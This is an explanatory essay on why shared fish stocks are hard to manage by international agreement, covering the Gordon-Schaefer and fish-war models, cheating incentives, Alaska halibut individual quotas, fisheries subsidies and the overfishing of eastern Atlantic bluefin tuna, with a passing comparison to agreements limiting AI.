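# International fisheries agreements as hard cases of cooperation, and what they suggest for limits on AI

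## Why shared fish stocks are hard to protect by agreement

International fisheries agreements are treaties in which governments set common rules for fish that more than one country catches. Governments need them because fish cross borders. A stock of cod or tuna may spend part of its life in one country's waters, part in another's and part on the open ocean, and the fleets in all these places catch from the same stock. Fish are also what economists call rivalrous, meaning that one party's use leaves less for the others. Iceland cannot land a tonne of fish that Norway has already landed. An agreement therefore has to settle how much all the parties together may catch, and then how to divide it among them.

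Munro's *On the Management of Shared Fish Stocks* cites an estimate by the fisheries scientist John Caddy that 1,000 to 1,500 stocks cross from one country's waters into another's. Caddy thought that very few of them were under effective joint management. His estimate leaves out stocks that range onto the high seas, where the record looks worse. According to the trade publication Responsible Seafood Advocate, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) judged that fleets fish 64.5 percent of the world's stocks sustainably, while a Duke University analysis of high-seas management classed 56 percent of stocks as overexploited or declining. The two assessments use different categories, so the comparison is only rough. Agreements to limit AI could meet a related difficulty, since rivals also cannot share a lead or a scarce chip.

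The political scientist Arild Underdal calls a cooperation problem malign when each party gains by defecting and the parties' interests conflict. Agreeing on a common radio frequency for distress calls is benign by comparison, because nobody gains by using a different one. Mitchell (2006) explains in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that Underdal and colleagues judge how malign a problem is by the incentives of the game, the asymmetries between the parties and the cleavages among them. A shared fishery is malign by all three measures. The country that takes an extra tonne keeps the whole price, while the loss of future fish falls on everyone. Some countries are on the coast, and others send large vessels from far away. Coastal and distant-water states then tend to take opposite sides in one dispute after another.

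Mitchell objects that the label lumps these features together. It helps in judging how hard a problem is, but much less in predicting what kind of rules states will write. Young (2011) goes further in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, finding that the design of an agreement often matters more than whether the problem is benign or malign. States that were generally friendly did poorly at conserving Atlantic tunas, while leading states on both sides of the Cold War launched a successful regime for Antarctica.

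### A fishery with one owner, and with none

The standard economic explanation comes from *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954), which traced most of what people call depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the resources of the sea yield no economic rent. Rent is the surplus left after all costs, including a normal wage for the crew and a normal return on the boat. The owner of good farmland collects its rent and so has a reason to look after the soil. Because nobody owns an open fishery, any surplus attracts more boats until the surplus is gone.

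Economists joined this argument to a growth equation that the biologist Milner Schaefer applied to fisheries. The resulting Gordon-Schaefer model has three parts:

- **Growth.** A stock of X tonnes adds rX(1 − X/K) tonnes a year. K is the size the stock would reach without fishing, and r is its fastest proportional rate of growth. Growth is slow when there are few parents and slow again when the sea is nearly full. It peaks at half of K.
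- **Catch.** E vessels take qEX tonnes a year, where q is the share of the stock that one vessel takes.
- **Profit.** At a price p per tonne and a yearly cost c per vessel, the fleet earns pqEX − cE.

A fish stock stays constant when the catch equals the stock's growth. Setting qEX equal to rX(1 − X/K) gives X = K(1 − qE/r), so each added vessel lowers this steady-state stock by the same amount.

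In one example, a stock has an intrinsic growth rate of r = 0.4 a year and a carrying capacity of K = 1,000,000 tonnes. Each vessel catches a thousandth of the stock each year (q = 0.001) and costs $300,000 a year to run, and fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. The yearly profit from E vessels, once the stock settles at a steady size, is then 700,000E − 2,500E² dollars.

A sole owner stops adding vessels when the next one would add nothing to profit, which happens at 140 vessels and a profit of $49 million. The owner could land more fish with 200 vessels, which would bring in 100,000 tonnes, the largest catch the stock can sustain. But the last 60 vessels would cost more than their additional fish would sell for, and profit would fall to $40 million.

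With open access, skippers don't take damage to the stock into account. Each compares one boat's revenue with its cost, and at 140 vessels each boat makes a profit of $350,000 a year, so others join. Entry stops at 280 vessels, where total revenue and total cost are both $84 million and nobody makes a profit. The 280 boats land 84,000 tonnes, compared with 91,000 for the sole owner's 140. Economists call this outcome bionomic equilibrium. In a technical paper on shared stocks, FAO treats it as a benchmark of how badly a fishery can go.

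### Six governments and one stock

Most shared stocks lie between those extremes. A handful of governments fish them, and each can control only its own fleet. Gordon Munro began the economic study of this case in 1979, treating it as a bargain between two countries that may differ in their fishing costs and in how much they care about the future. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) examined what happens when two countries make no bargain. In its model, each country chooses its catch every season, knowing that the other does the same and that both catches affect the remaining stock. The countries do not compete in the market, so each harms the other only by leaving fewer fish.

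Levhari and Mirman solved the case in which a country's benefit rises with the logarithm of its catch. Suppose growth and patience are such that a single owner would leave 80 percent of the stock in the water each season. Two countries sharing the stock, each responding as well as it can to the other, would leave about 67 percent. Both plan ahead and understand the consequences, but each leaves fewer fish because the other will share the gains from any it leaves. The mathematician Colin Clark independently reached the same general conclusion the same year.

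In the worked example, six identical countries can fish the same stock. Each picks the fleet that earns it the most, given the fleets of the other five. When it adds a vessel, it counts the fall in its own catch and ignores the fall in theirs. The only outcome in which no country wants to change the size of its fleet is 40 vessels each.

| Who decides | Vessels | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Total yearly profit |
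|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 140 | 650,000 | 91,000 | $49 million |
| Six countries, separately | 240 | 400,000 | 96,000 | $24 million |
| Open access | 280 | 300,000 | 84,000 | none |

The six countries land slightly more fish than the sole owner would but earn only half the profit. Total profit falls sharply as more countries share the stock. Two countries choosing separately would earn $43.6 million between them, and twelve would earn $13.9 million.

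A study that FAO cites of the hake shared by Angola, Namibia and South Africa estimated that the lack of effective joint management had cost about 25 percent of the fishery's potential net benefits. The Gordon-Schaefer model with three identical countries also gives a loss of 25 percent, though the match must be partly luck, since these three countries are far from identical. Pacific salmon is the more telling example, because the United States and Canada are rich, manage fisheries competently and had no doubt that cooperation would benefit both. Before their 1985 treaty, each held back projects to enlarge its own salmon runs for fear that the other's boats would catch the extra fish. The treaty later broke down and the two countries went back to competing, which badly harmed the stocks, until they repaired the agreement in 1999.

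Countries sometimes gain little by cooperating over a shared stock. Canada and the United States also shared the scallops of Georges Bank in the 1980s, but adult scallops barely move, so each fleet's catch had little effect on the other's.

### When is a promise worth keeping?

If the six countries agree to run the sole owner's fleet of 140 vessels and split it equally, each has about 23 vessels and earns $8.2 million a year, about twice the $4 million it earned before. But if five keep to the agreement, the sixth does best by expanding to about 82 vessels. It then earns $16.7 million, and the others earn $4.8 million each. All six face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

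Countries that share a fish stock meet again each season, so they can retaliate against one that cheats. *The Great Fish War* (1982), a Caltech working paper that borrows Levhari and Mirman's title, used the theory of repeated games to analyze when the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement. The simplest threat is that if any country cheats, all of them permanently go back to choosing their catches separately.

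Write δ for what a dollar next season is worth today. A country that keeps its promise earns $8.2 million every season. One that cheats earns $16.7 million once and $4 million a season from then on. Restraint pays if

8.2/(1 − δ) ≥ 16.7 + 4δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ (16.7 − 8.2)/(16.7 − 4), or about 0.67. That is not demanding. A government would have to discount the future at nearly 50 percent a year before cheating paid.

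This assumes that the others notice within one season. If cheating takes three seasons to detect and nothing else changes, a cheating country collects $16.7 million in each of those seasons before the punishment begins. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.67, so δ must be at least 0.88, and any government with a discount rate above about 14 percent would cheat. A minister with an election next year, or a fleet with loans to repay, may well be that impatient.

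### Where the model is too kind

Both thresholds are probably too low, because the arithmetic compares steady states and leaves out the years in between, when cheating is more profitable. When one country first sends out 82 vessels, the stock is still at the 650,000 tonnes that everyone's restraint built up, so that country's first-season profit would be nearer $29 million than $16.7 million. The punishment also takes time to hurt the cheating country, because the stock has to run down first.

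Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, built a model that deals with this. A cheat can strip the stock in one season, down to the point where another tonne costs as much to catch as it sells for. The others notice after that season and fish the same way ever after. Restraint pays as long as the number of countries, N, satisfies

N < [δ/(1 − δ)] × (joint profit under restraint − joint profit after breakdown) / (profit from stripping the stock).

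A country that strips the stock keeps the gain, while the loss is spread over all N countries, so the temptation to strip it grows with the number of members. For a stock that grows by at most 20 percent a year and is cheap to fish, Hannesson found that an agreement could hold among at most two countries when δ is 0.9, three at 0.95 and fifteen at 0.99. Higher fishing costs make agreements easier to sustain because they reduce the gain from stripping the stock. With the growth rate and costs of the worked example, Hannesson's condition requires a δ of about 0.92 for six countries, compared with 0.67 in the steady-state version.

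Unequal costs make cooperation harder still. If one country fishes somewhat more cheaply than the rest, it loses less when the agreement breaks down, and the number of countries that can cooperate drops to little more than two. Payments between countries could ease this by letting the low-cost fleet do the fishing and compensate the others. Hannesson's permanent punishment is also harsher than necessary. A long enough period of retaliation deters just as well and allows cooperation to resume afterward.

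Other simplifications matter more. In the model, everybody knows the size of the stock, whereas real negotiators argue over estimates, and a country that dislikes a low limit can dispute the science behind it. The price is constant, and a stock can recover from any level above zero, which some real stocks have failed to do. Catch per vessel falls in proportion to the stock, but fish that gather in dense schools stay easy to find as their numbers fall, so fishing them can stay profitable at much lower stock levels. The list of countries is also fixed, which is the model's least realistic assumption for the high seas.

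### The race to fish, and too many boats

The obvious remedy is a total allowable catch (TAC), the most that all fleets together may take from a stock in a season. A TAC can protect the fish while competition between boats still destroys the profits. If the six countries set it at the sole owner's 91,000 tonnes and enforce it perfectly, but do not divide it up, every tonne belongs to whoever lands it first. In the resulting "race to fish", skippers buy bigger engines and go out in bad weather because the season will close if they wait.

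In the worked example, a vessel fishing a stock of 650,000 tonnes can land 650 tonnes in a full season, so 140 vessels would need the whole season to fill the limit. Those vessels would be very profitable, so others would join. If a vessel costs $300,000 a year whether it fishes or sits in port, vessels keep joining until about 303 share the $91 million of revenue. They fill the limit in less than half the season and spend the rest tied up. The stock is as healthy as under a sole owner, but the $49 million that 140 vessels would have made in profit is spent on surplus vessels.

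Overcapacity, a fleet able to catch much more than the stock or the quota allows, then becomes a political problem. Owners with idle boats and bank loans have a strong incentive to press for a higher limit, and to look for another stock or another flag if they do not get one. Countries also have a motive to build too many vessels. According to FAO, governments have usually divided shared stocks by past catches and by how much of the stock lives in each country's waters. A country that expects a negotiation can therefore improve its claim by fishing hard beforehand. FAO was confident that where countries manage a shared stock separately, excess capacity will persist whatever international plans of action they adopt. One remedy is to give each vessel, firm or country a catch share, a fixed portion of the total allowable catch (TAC), which removes the incentive to catch fish before others do.

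### Who may make rules, and where

In an open-access fishery, nobody may keep anyone else out. Much of the law of the sea since the 1970s has been an attempt to change that. Coastal states once controlled fishing only out to 12 nautical miles at most. The Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United Nations (1982) adopted after nine years of negotiation, allows each of them an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) of up to 200 nautical miles. Inside its zone, the coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish and sets the allowable catch. It must prevent overexploitation, using the best scientific evidence it has, and give other states access to any part of the catch that its own fleet cannot take. By one estimate, these zones enclose as much as 90 percent of the world's wild-caught fish resources. As a result, many fisheries that had been open to all came to have one owner or a few.

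The Convention obliges neighbouring states to "seek" agreement on conserving stocks that cross from one zone into another, but not to reach it. If talks fail, each state manages the fish on its own side, so they choose separately, as in the worked example.

The same United Nations Convention defines the high seas as all the sea outside any state's EEZ, territorial sea, internal or archipelagic waters. Every state has the right to let its nationals fish there, subject to its treaty obligations and to the rights, duties and interests of coastal states. The negotiators left the balance between that right and these limits vague. They thought little was at stake because they believed only about a tenth of fishable resources lay so far out. Swan (2024), in *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, cites figures showing that the high seas' share of marine catches rose from about 5 percent in the 1970s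 to more than 10 percent in the 1980s.

Most of the trouble involved straddling stocks, which live on both sides of the line between an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) and the high seas, and highly migratory species such as tuna, which travel through both. If a coastal state cut its own catch, foreign vessels could still take the fish just outside the line. In the central Bering Sea, American and Russian waters surround a pocket of high seas known as the Doughnut Hole. Several distant-water fleets fished its pollock alongside the two coastal states, with no joint management. FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks* describes the result as plunder.

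Governments responded with the UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), which came into force in 2001 and had 93 parties, including the European Union, in 2023. The parties must keep their rules inside and outside the EEZ compatible, act cautiously when data are poor, and prevent or eliminate excess fishing capacity. They are to do this mostly through regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs), treaty bodies in which states set rules for shared or high-seas stocks. Boarding was the hardest point to negotiate. Coastal states wanted inspectors to be able to stop another country's vessel on the high seas, and distant-water states argued that arresting it would break international law. They compromised on basic boarding procedures that apply where a region has not arranged something else. A newer treaty on high-seas biodiversity took effect in January 2026 with 83 parties, as IISD's *BBNJ Agreement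 Enters into Force* (2026) reports, but RFMOs still set catch limits.

An RFMO typically works on a yearly cycle. Members report their catches, scientists from the member countries assess the stock and advise on a limit, and government delegates then meet as a commission to adopt a TAC and divide it. Each government has to turn the decision into rules for its own vessels. The 1995 Agreement requires procedures that let members act in good time, but does not specify whether they decide by vote or by consensus. Many RFMOs also have an objection procedure, which lets a member opt out of a decision by objecting before a deadline. Delegates can therefore bargain over the scientific advice, and a government that dislikes the outcome may be able to block it or opt out of it.

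Another difficulty is that a treaty binds only the states that are party to it. Under the 1995 Agreement, only members of an RFMO, or states that agree to apply its rules, may fish the stocks it manages. A state outside the Agreement can reply that it never accepted that condition and still has the older freedom to fish. According to FAO, a foreign boat that fishes in an EEZ without permission is fishing illegally and the coastal state can chase it out, but the same boat on the high seas under a non-member's flag is only "unregulated", and what the members may do about it is much less clear.

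Australia, New Zealand and Japan set up a joint commission to manage southern bluefin tuna in 1994 and had some success at first. By the end of the decade the commission was close to breakdown, and two studies emphasize the role of non-member fleets that had begun fishing the stock. Game theory suggests that this was more than bad luck. If the only way to stop free riding is to persuade outsiders to join voluntarily, often no more than two countries can sustain full cooperation.

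Admitting the outsiders can also weaken the incentive to cooperate. States with a "real interest" in a fishery may join its RFMO, and the existing members have to accommodate them. If six more countries joined the agreement in the worked example on equal terms, each founder's share would fall from $8.2 million to $4.1 million, hardly more than the $4 million it made when the original six fished separately. Founders who expect this may decide that rebuilding the stock is not worth the sacrifice. A country with no fishing tradition can also become an outsider, because a vessel on the high seas is subject mainly to the authority of its flag state, the state that registers it, and an owner who dislikes the rules can register the vessel somewhere else.

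## Alaska halibut: individual quotas and the race to fish

Boats compete for the same fish within a country as well as across borders, but within a country one government can divide up the catch and punish anyone who takes too much. Pacific halibut shows how much difference that makes. A joint US-Canadian commission sets a total allowable catch for each stretch of coast. The United States alone decides how its fishermen share the Alaskan part, and until 1995 it let them race for it.

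Many more boats entered the fishery in the late 1970s and 1980s, and managers kept shortening the season to compensate. Before 1995 the fleet was catching its quota in two or three 24-hour openings, according to Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. Crews set more line than they could haul back before closing time, and the abandoned hooks kept catching fish. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) estimates that this killed 0.8 million to 3.3 million pounds of halibut a year in the decade before 1995. Processing plants received a glut of fish within days and froze most of it, which lowered the price. The state agency CFEC notes that small boats were in particular danger when an opening fell in bad weather.

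The fleet stayed close to the catch limit from 1992 to 1994, with landings averaging 48.2 million pounds, about 2 percent over the limit of 47.1 million. Most of the waste came from surplus boats, lost gear and poorly handled fish, much as the Gordon-Schaefer model predicts for a fishery with a shared limit and no individual shares.

The Council, which writes federal fishing rules off Alaska, deliberated for fourteen years before a remedy took effect, as Pautzke and Oliver (1997) recount in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut*. Seattle-based owners favored restricting entry. Alaskan owners mostly opposed it, because they expected Seattle owners to receive much of the quota based on their larger past catches.

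### How the quotas work

Individual fishing quotas are a type of catch share. The government gave the initial quotas to people and companies that had owned or leased a vessel landing halibut between 1988 and 1990, and based each one's allocation on its best five years from 1984 to 1990. The Council chose the quota system in December 1991. If catches after 1990 had counted, owners would have had a reason to fish harder while the rules were still under discussion.

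Each recipient got a number of quota shares in a particular area. Every year the shares turn into pounds of fish:

pounds allowed = (holder's shares ÷ all shares in the area) × the area's catch limit.

One area in the Gulf of Alaska had about 185 million quota shares in 2016, and a person with 100,000 of them could land 3,968 pounds of halibut. Doubling the area's catch limit would have doubled that allowance. Holders can fish at any time in the season. If they catch slightly too much, they lose the same amount from the next year's allowance. Exceeding the allowance by more than 10 percent can lead to confiscation and a penalty.

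Holders can sell their shares, but the Council restricted the market from the start. Except for shares for vessels that process fish at sea, buyers generally need 150 days of experience as fishing crew, and most must be on board when their fish are caught. Shares also belong to vessel-size classes, and some small holdings come in blocks that can't be split. A vessel normally may not land more than 0.5 percent of the total halibut catch limit for all areas, and separate caps limit how many shares a person can hold.

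Enforcement relies on records that fisheries officials can check. Registered buyers report their purchases, and the National Marine Fisheries Service subtracts landings from each holder's allowance. Skippers of all but the smallest vessels keep logbooks. The Coast Guard also boards vessels at sea. It recorded 4 to 10 violations per hundred boardings of halibut boats between 2005 and 2014, and 17 in 2015. But boats fishing only for halibut do not have to carry satellite trackers, so a skipper can catch fish in one area and report them as caught in another. Since 2000, holders have paid for the programme's added costs through a fee of up to 3 percent of the value of their landings. The fee reached that ceiling in 2015.

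### What changed after 1995

The first season under the quotas ran from March 15 to November 15, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024). The fleet shrank quickly, and by 2014 it had 73 percent fewer active halibut vessels, as Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski report in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*. The prices in the table are the Council's revenue figures divided by its figures for landings.

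| | Before (1992–94) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Two or three 24-hour openings | About eight months |
| Landings against the limit | 2 percent over | Under it every year through 2015 |
| Share of halibut processed fresh | 20 percent | 48 percent on average, 1995–2014 |
| Price per pound, in 2010 dollars | $1.80 | $2.79 in 1995, $2.87 in 1997, $1.73 in 1998 |
| Halibut killed by lost gear, per year | 1.1 million pounds | 0.2 million pounds on average, 1995–2015 |

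The longer season is the clearest result of the quotas. The price is harder to interpret because the catch limit fell by a fifth in 1995, which would have raised the price anyway. The 1997 price is better evidence because landings were back to roughly their earlier level, but a year later the price was lower than before the quotas. Vessel numbers fell partly because the catch limit more than halved between 1995 and 2014, and owners pooled their quotas to make trips worthwhile. Szymkowiak and colleagues warn against crediting every change to the programme when there is no comparison fishery without it.

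Safety improved less than the early results suggested. Nobody died in the halibut and sablefish fleets for three straight years after the change, and the death rate over the first six years was significantly lower than before. But four vessel disasters killed seven people in 2005 and 2006. NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety institute, examined the years 1991 to 2015 for the Council's review and found no clear trend in the death rate. It had only four years of data from before the quotas, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. New Coast Guard safety rules also arrived at about the same time as the quotas, so it is hard to tell which caused the early drop. None of the four people who drowned after falling overboard between 2001 and 2015 was wearing a flotation device, a problem that quotas would not have fixed.

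### Do catch shares protect the fish?

The Alaska halibut fishery provides little evidence that individual quotas help fish stocks. Its catch limit rose to 59 million pounds in 2002 and then fell to 16 million in 2014. Biologists found no direct link between the quotas and the size of the stock, which shrank because halibut were growing more slowly and fewer young fish were joining it. The weight of undersized halibut that died after being thrown back rose from about 1.0 million pounds a year to an average of 1.4 million, probably in part because more fish were below the legal length.

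The broader case for catch shares rests largely on *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, in which Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) assembled catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of these fisheries had adopted individual quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest catch so far. By this definition, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among those with individual quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

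Quota fisheries are concentrated in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which may manage fish well even without quotas. Costello, Gaines and Lynham therefore matched them with other fisheries in the same marine ecosystem, or for the same kind of fish. The share of fisheries in collapse was still about 7 percentage points lower under quotas. Each further year under quotas lowered it by roughly another half a point, about enough to offset the yearly rise in fisheries without them. In their simulation, only 9 percent of fisheries would have been in collapse in 2003 if all had adopted quotas in 1970.

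I would not put much weight on that last number, and the comparison behind it has problems that matching by region cannot solve.

Catch is a poor measure of the number of fish in the sea, as Costello, Gaines and Lynham acknowledge. If a government closes a fishery so the stock can recover, these data will show a "collapse". Individual quotas also come with a scientific catch limit, which many of the other fisheries lacked, so the limit may explain much of the difference. The data end in 2003, when Alaskan halibut landings were still close to their peak. Landings fell by almost three quarters over the next eleven years.

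Later research supports a narrower claim. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) matched 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons. Essington (2010) found steadier catches in North American catch-share fisheries but no clear increase in fish stocks. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) found that catches in catch-share fisheries worldwide stayed more consistently near the quota, with no sign of larger stocks. Returning to the question in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) accept that later studies both reinforce and challenge the original finding.

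This pattern fits the incentives. A guaranteed share removes the reason to hurry. It does much less to make any one holder conserve fish, because someone with 0.1 percent of the quota bears only about 0.1 percent of the future loss from taking too much. Holders share an interest in a sensible limit, but somebody still has to set and enforce it.

### Who gained and who lost

The government gave the original shares to boat owners for free, and the owners could sell them. Crew members got nothing unless they had owned or leased a vessel themselves, and anyone who came later had to buy in. Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared as owners combined their quotas on fewer boats, although the remaining jobs are likely to be steadier and better paid over a season. The fee covers only the cost of running the programme, so the public collects none of the rent. An auction at the start could have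 changed that, but many of the original recipients have since sold their shares, and charging the new holders would make them pay twice.

Basing shares on recent landings also left out people with much older claims. In December 1994 the Native Village of Eyak, an Alaska Native tribe, asked what its quota was. Officials replied that they had no record of a qualifying vessel and that the deadline had passed in July. Eyak and four other tribes sued and eventually lost by one vote on an appeals panel. The majority accepted that the tribes had long used these waters but found that they had never been able to keep others out.

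The Council's restrictions on trading were meant to limit this kind of damage, and they partly worked. In 2014 only 5 percent of halibut vessels were within 10 percent of the cap on landings. When shares began to leave small coastal villages, the Council let 42 communities buy quota and lease it to residents, starting in 2004. But according to one estimate the Council cites, the restrictions reduced the value of the halibut fishery by about $117 million over the life of the programme, because they kept quota from moving to cheaper boats. Owners also found ways around them. The original recipients of quota could hire a skipper instead of going to sea, and hired skippers landed 40 percent of the catch covered by the owner-on-board rules in 2014, up from 13 percent in 1995.

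### Limiting licences and buying out boats

Governments that do not want to divide the catch can limit the number of boats instead. The trouble is that a licence holder can buy a bigger engine. Suppose a government issues 140 licences in the worked example, where the catch limit of 91,000 tonnes is worth $91 million. If owners can add fishing power as cheaply as they could add boats, each will keep investing as long as a dollar spent brings in more than a dollar of fish. With N licences, the fleet's spending settles at

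$91 million × (N − 1)/N.

That leaves a total profit of only $650,000 across the 140 licences. The fleet has the fishing power of about 301 of the original vessels, compared with 303 when anyone could enter. Rules on vessel length and gear can slow the growth in each vessel's fishing power, but owners then look for improvements the rules do not cover.

Under a vessel buyback, the government pays owners to leave the fishery. Buying out 163 of the 303 vessels would restore the profit of $350,000 for each that remained, but that profit would again give others a reason to enter or the remaining owners a reason to upgrade. A buyback can therefore speed up a reduction that some other rule makes permanent, but it does little without such a rule. If owners expect another buyback, it may even encourage them to build more vessels. Tradable quotas produce a kind of buyback without public money, since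 owners who want to stay pay those who want to leave.

### Why governments subsidize too many boats

Many governments instead pay to keep boats fishing. *Updated Estimates and Analysis of Global Fisheries Subsidies* (Sumaila et al., 2019) puts total fisheries subsidies at about $35 billion for 2018 and classes about $22 billion of that as likely to increase fishing capacity. Subsidies for fuel and boat building are typical examples.

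In the worked example, a yearly subsidy of $100,000 per vessel would expand the open-access fleet from 280 to 320 vessels, cutting the stock from 300,000 to 200,000 tonnes and the catch from 84,000 to 64,000 tonnes. The subsidy would cost taxpayers $32 million a year, and the fishermen would still make no profit.

A country that shares a stock can still gain by subsidizing its fleet. If one of the six countries in the example offers $100,000 a vessel, its fleet grows from 40 vessels to about 74, and each of the other fleets shrinks to about 34. The subsidizing country earns $6.4 million after deducting the subsidy, up from $4 million, while each of the others earns $2.9 million. But if all six subsidize, each ends up with about $650,000. A government that stopped subsidizing on its own would leave more fish for the other countries' fleets, so a remedy has to be international.

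The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which entered into force in September 2025, is a first attempt. It bans three kinds of support among the members that have accepted it:

- subsidies to vessels or operators that a responsible authority has found to be engaged in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing;
- subsidies for fishing a stock that the responsible authority recognizes as overfished, unless the subsidy or other measures serve to rebuild it;
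- subsidies for fishing on the high seas where no RFMO has authority.

The agreement does not cover general subsidies for fuel and boat construction, which lead to excess fleets. A government can keep subsidizing boats that fish legally on a healthy stock until the stock is no longer healthy. Ministers tried and failed to close this gap in Abu Dhabi in early 2024, and India was among the objectors. Developing countries argue that richer countries built their fleets with subsidies and should not now deny others the same chance.

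The negotiators gave WTO members until September 2029, four years after the agreement entered into force, to adopt comprehensive rules. If members miss that deadline, the agreement terminates unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. This puts pressure on governments that value the existing bans to agree on the remaining rules. It also gives leverage to governments that would like the bans to end, because the WTO normally decides by consensus.

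## Atlantic bluefin tuna: quotas set above the scientific advice

No single government can divide up the catch of Atlantic bluefin tuna the way the United States does with Alaskan halibut, because the fish cross the ocean and boats from more than 50 countries have caught them at one time or another. The fish grow to more than three metres, and a single one can be worth tens of thousands of dollars in Japan. Since the late 1960s governments have managed them through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), an RFMO with about 50 members.

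ICCAT treats bluefin as two stocks, divided by a line down the middle of the Atlantic. The eastern stock breeds in the Mediterranean and is about ten times as large as the western one. Its quota is the clearest case of quota inflation by joint decision. In 2006 ICCAT's scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes, and the members agreed on a limit almost twice as high. Quota inflation can also happen without a joint decision, when countries set separate quotas that add up to too much, as with Northeast Atlantic mackerel.

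### Making the total fit the claims

Members first set quotas above the scientific advice in the western Atlantic. According to *The Journey from Overfishing to Sustainability for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna, Thunnus thynnus* (Porch, Bonhommeau and colleagues, 2019), scientists advised in 1981 that the western catch should be "as near zero as feasible". Members agreed on 1,160 tonnes for 1982, then raised the quota to 2,660 tonnes a year later because the lower one had caused hardship.

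In the east, ICCAT's first general catch controls limited each member to its catch in 1993 or 1994, whichever was higher, according to CITES's *Summary of measures taken historically by ICCAT for bluefin tuna*. The members that had caught the most were therefore allowed the most. For 1999 ICCAT set a total allowable catch of 32,000 tonnes, just under the 33,000 that its scientists had called unsustainable. It kept similar limits until 2006, while the fleets took about 50,000 tonnes a year.

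In 2006 the scientists estimated that the stock had declined substantially. They advised closing the Mediterranean fishery during the spawning season and protecting more of the young fish, which would have cut the catch to about 15,000 tonnes. At that year's meeting in Dubrovnik, delegates from Canada and Japan warned of a collapse, and Norway's delegates suggested that perhaps there should be no eastern catch. Members then adopted a 15-year recovery plan that set the TAC at 29,500 tonnes for 2007 and lowered it gradually to 25,500 by 2010.

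They left the division of the catch to a separate meeting in Tokyo two months later. The figures in ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2006-07* (2008) suggest why a limit of 15,000 tonnes would have been hard to agree on. Japan proposed 16,820 tonnes for the European Community, 2,831 for Morocco and 1,283 for Libya. If 15,000 tonnes had been divided in the same proportions, the Community would have received about 8,550 tonnes and Morocco about 1,440. Every delegation would have had to tell its fleet to halve its catch.

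Libya found its share too small and circulated its own table of quotas. The table raised Libya's quota by 74 percent, doubled Turkey's, and gave everyone else 6.6 percent more than Japan had proposed, except South Korea, whose line was blank. Nobody had to give anything up, because the quotas totalled about 33,100 tonnes, some 3,600 more than the total allowable catch that members had just agreed.

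The other members rejected this and adopted a revised version of Japan's table by 13 votes to 2. Libya and Turkey then declared their own limits, which together exceeded what Japan's first table had offered them by about 2,900 tonnes. So the members defended their total against two late claims, but that total was already large enough to cover everyone else's claims.

Members also enlarged their quotas after the meetings, because a country that reported catching less than its quota could add the difference to a later year's quota. WWF's *Race for the last bluefin* (2008) calculates that these adjustments added 39,366 tonnes of fishing rights between 1996 and 2006. Yet some of the countries claiming unused quota were widely thought to be hiding catches.

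The table compares advice, limits and catches for the eastern stock, in tonnes. The figures come from Porch and colleagues and from Bjørndal's *The Northeast Atlantic and Mediterranean Bluefin Tuna Fishery* (2021).

| Year | Scientific advice | Agreed TAC | Estimated catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Under 33,000 (from the 1990s) | 32,000 | About 50,000 |
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 | 61,000 to 63,000 |
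| 2008 | About 15,000 | 28,500 | 26,460 |
| 2009 | About 15,000 | 22,000 | Within the TAC |
| 2010 | About 15,000 | 13,500 | Within the TAC |

Catches probably fell less in 2008 than the last column shows. Up to 2007 the column includes the scientists' estimate of unreported catches, based partly on how much the fleet could catch. From 2008 it includes only what members reported.

### A fleet that could not live on its quota

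Most of the excess catch came from purse seiners, which surround a school of tuna with a net and then draw the net closed underneath. WWF counted 617 purse seiners in the Mediterranean in 2008 and estimated that they could catch 54,783 tonnes a year, nearly twice the TAC for all types of vessel. Owners had added 229 since 1997, including 25 still under construction.

WWF was campaigning to close the fishery at the time, and its estimate includes 240 Turkish vessels that could also fish for other species. Without any Turkish vessels, the estimated potential catch is still about 35,600 tonnes, well above the limit.

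The newer boats were also expensive. WWF estimated that those built in the previous decade would need to catch 41,631 tonnes of bluefin a year to cover their costs and make a minimal profit, if they caught nothing else. That was 1.3 times all the quotas for 2007 combined.

Tuna ranching gave owners the reason to build. Bluefin gather to spawn in early summer, when their meat is too lean for the best sashimi. From the mid-1990s, crews increasingly kept their catch alive and transferred it to floating cages, where farmers fattened the fish for about six months before selling them to Japan. By 2008 the Mediterranean ranches had room for almost 60,000 tonnes.

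Ranching also made catches easy to hide. Fish are not weighed when they swim from a net into a cage, and six months of feeding can add up to 60 percent to their weight. A ranch that exports 160 tonnes may have started with 100 tonnes of fish that grew by 60 percent, or with 130 tonnes that grew by 23 percent. An inspector who sees only the export papers cannot tell which. WWF also cites a study of four Italian seiners that each caught more than three times their quota in the summer of 2001.

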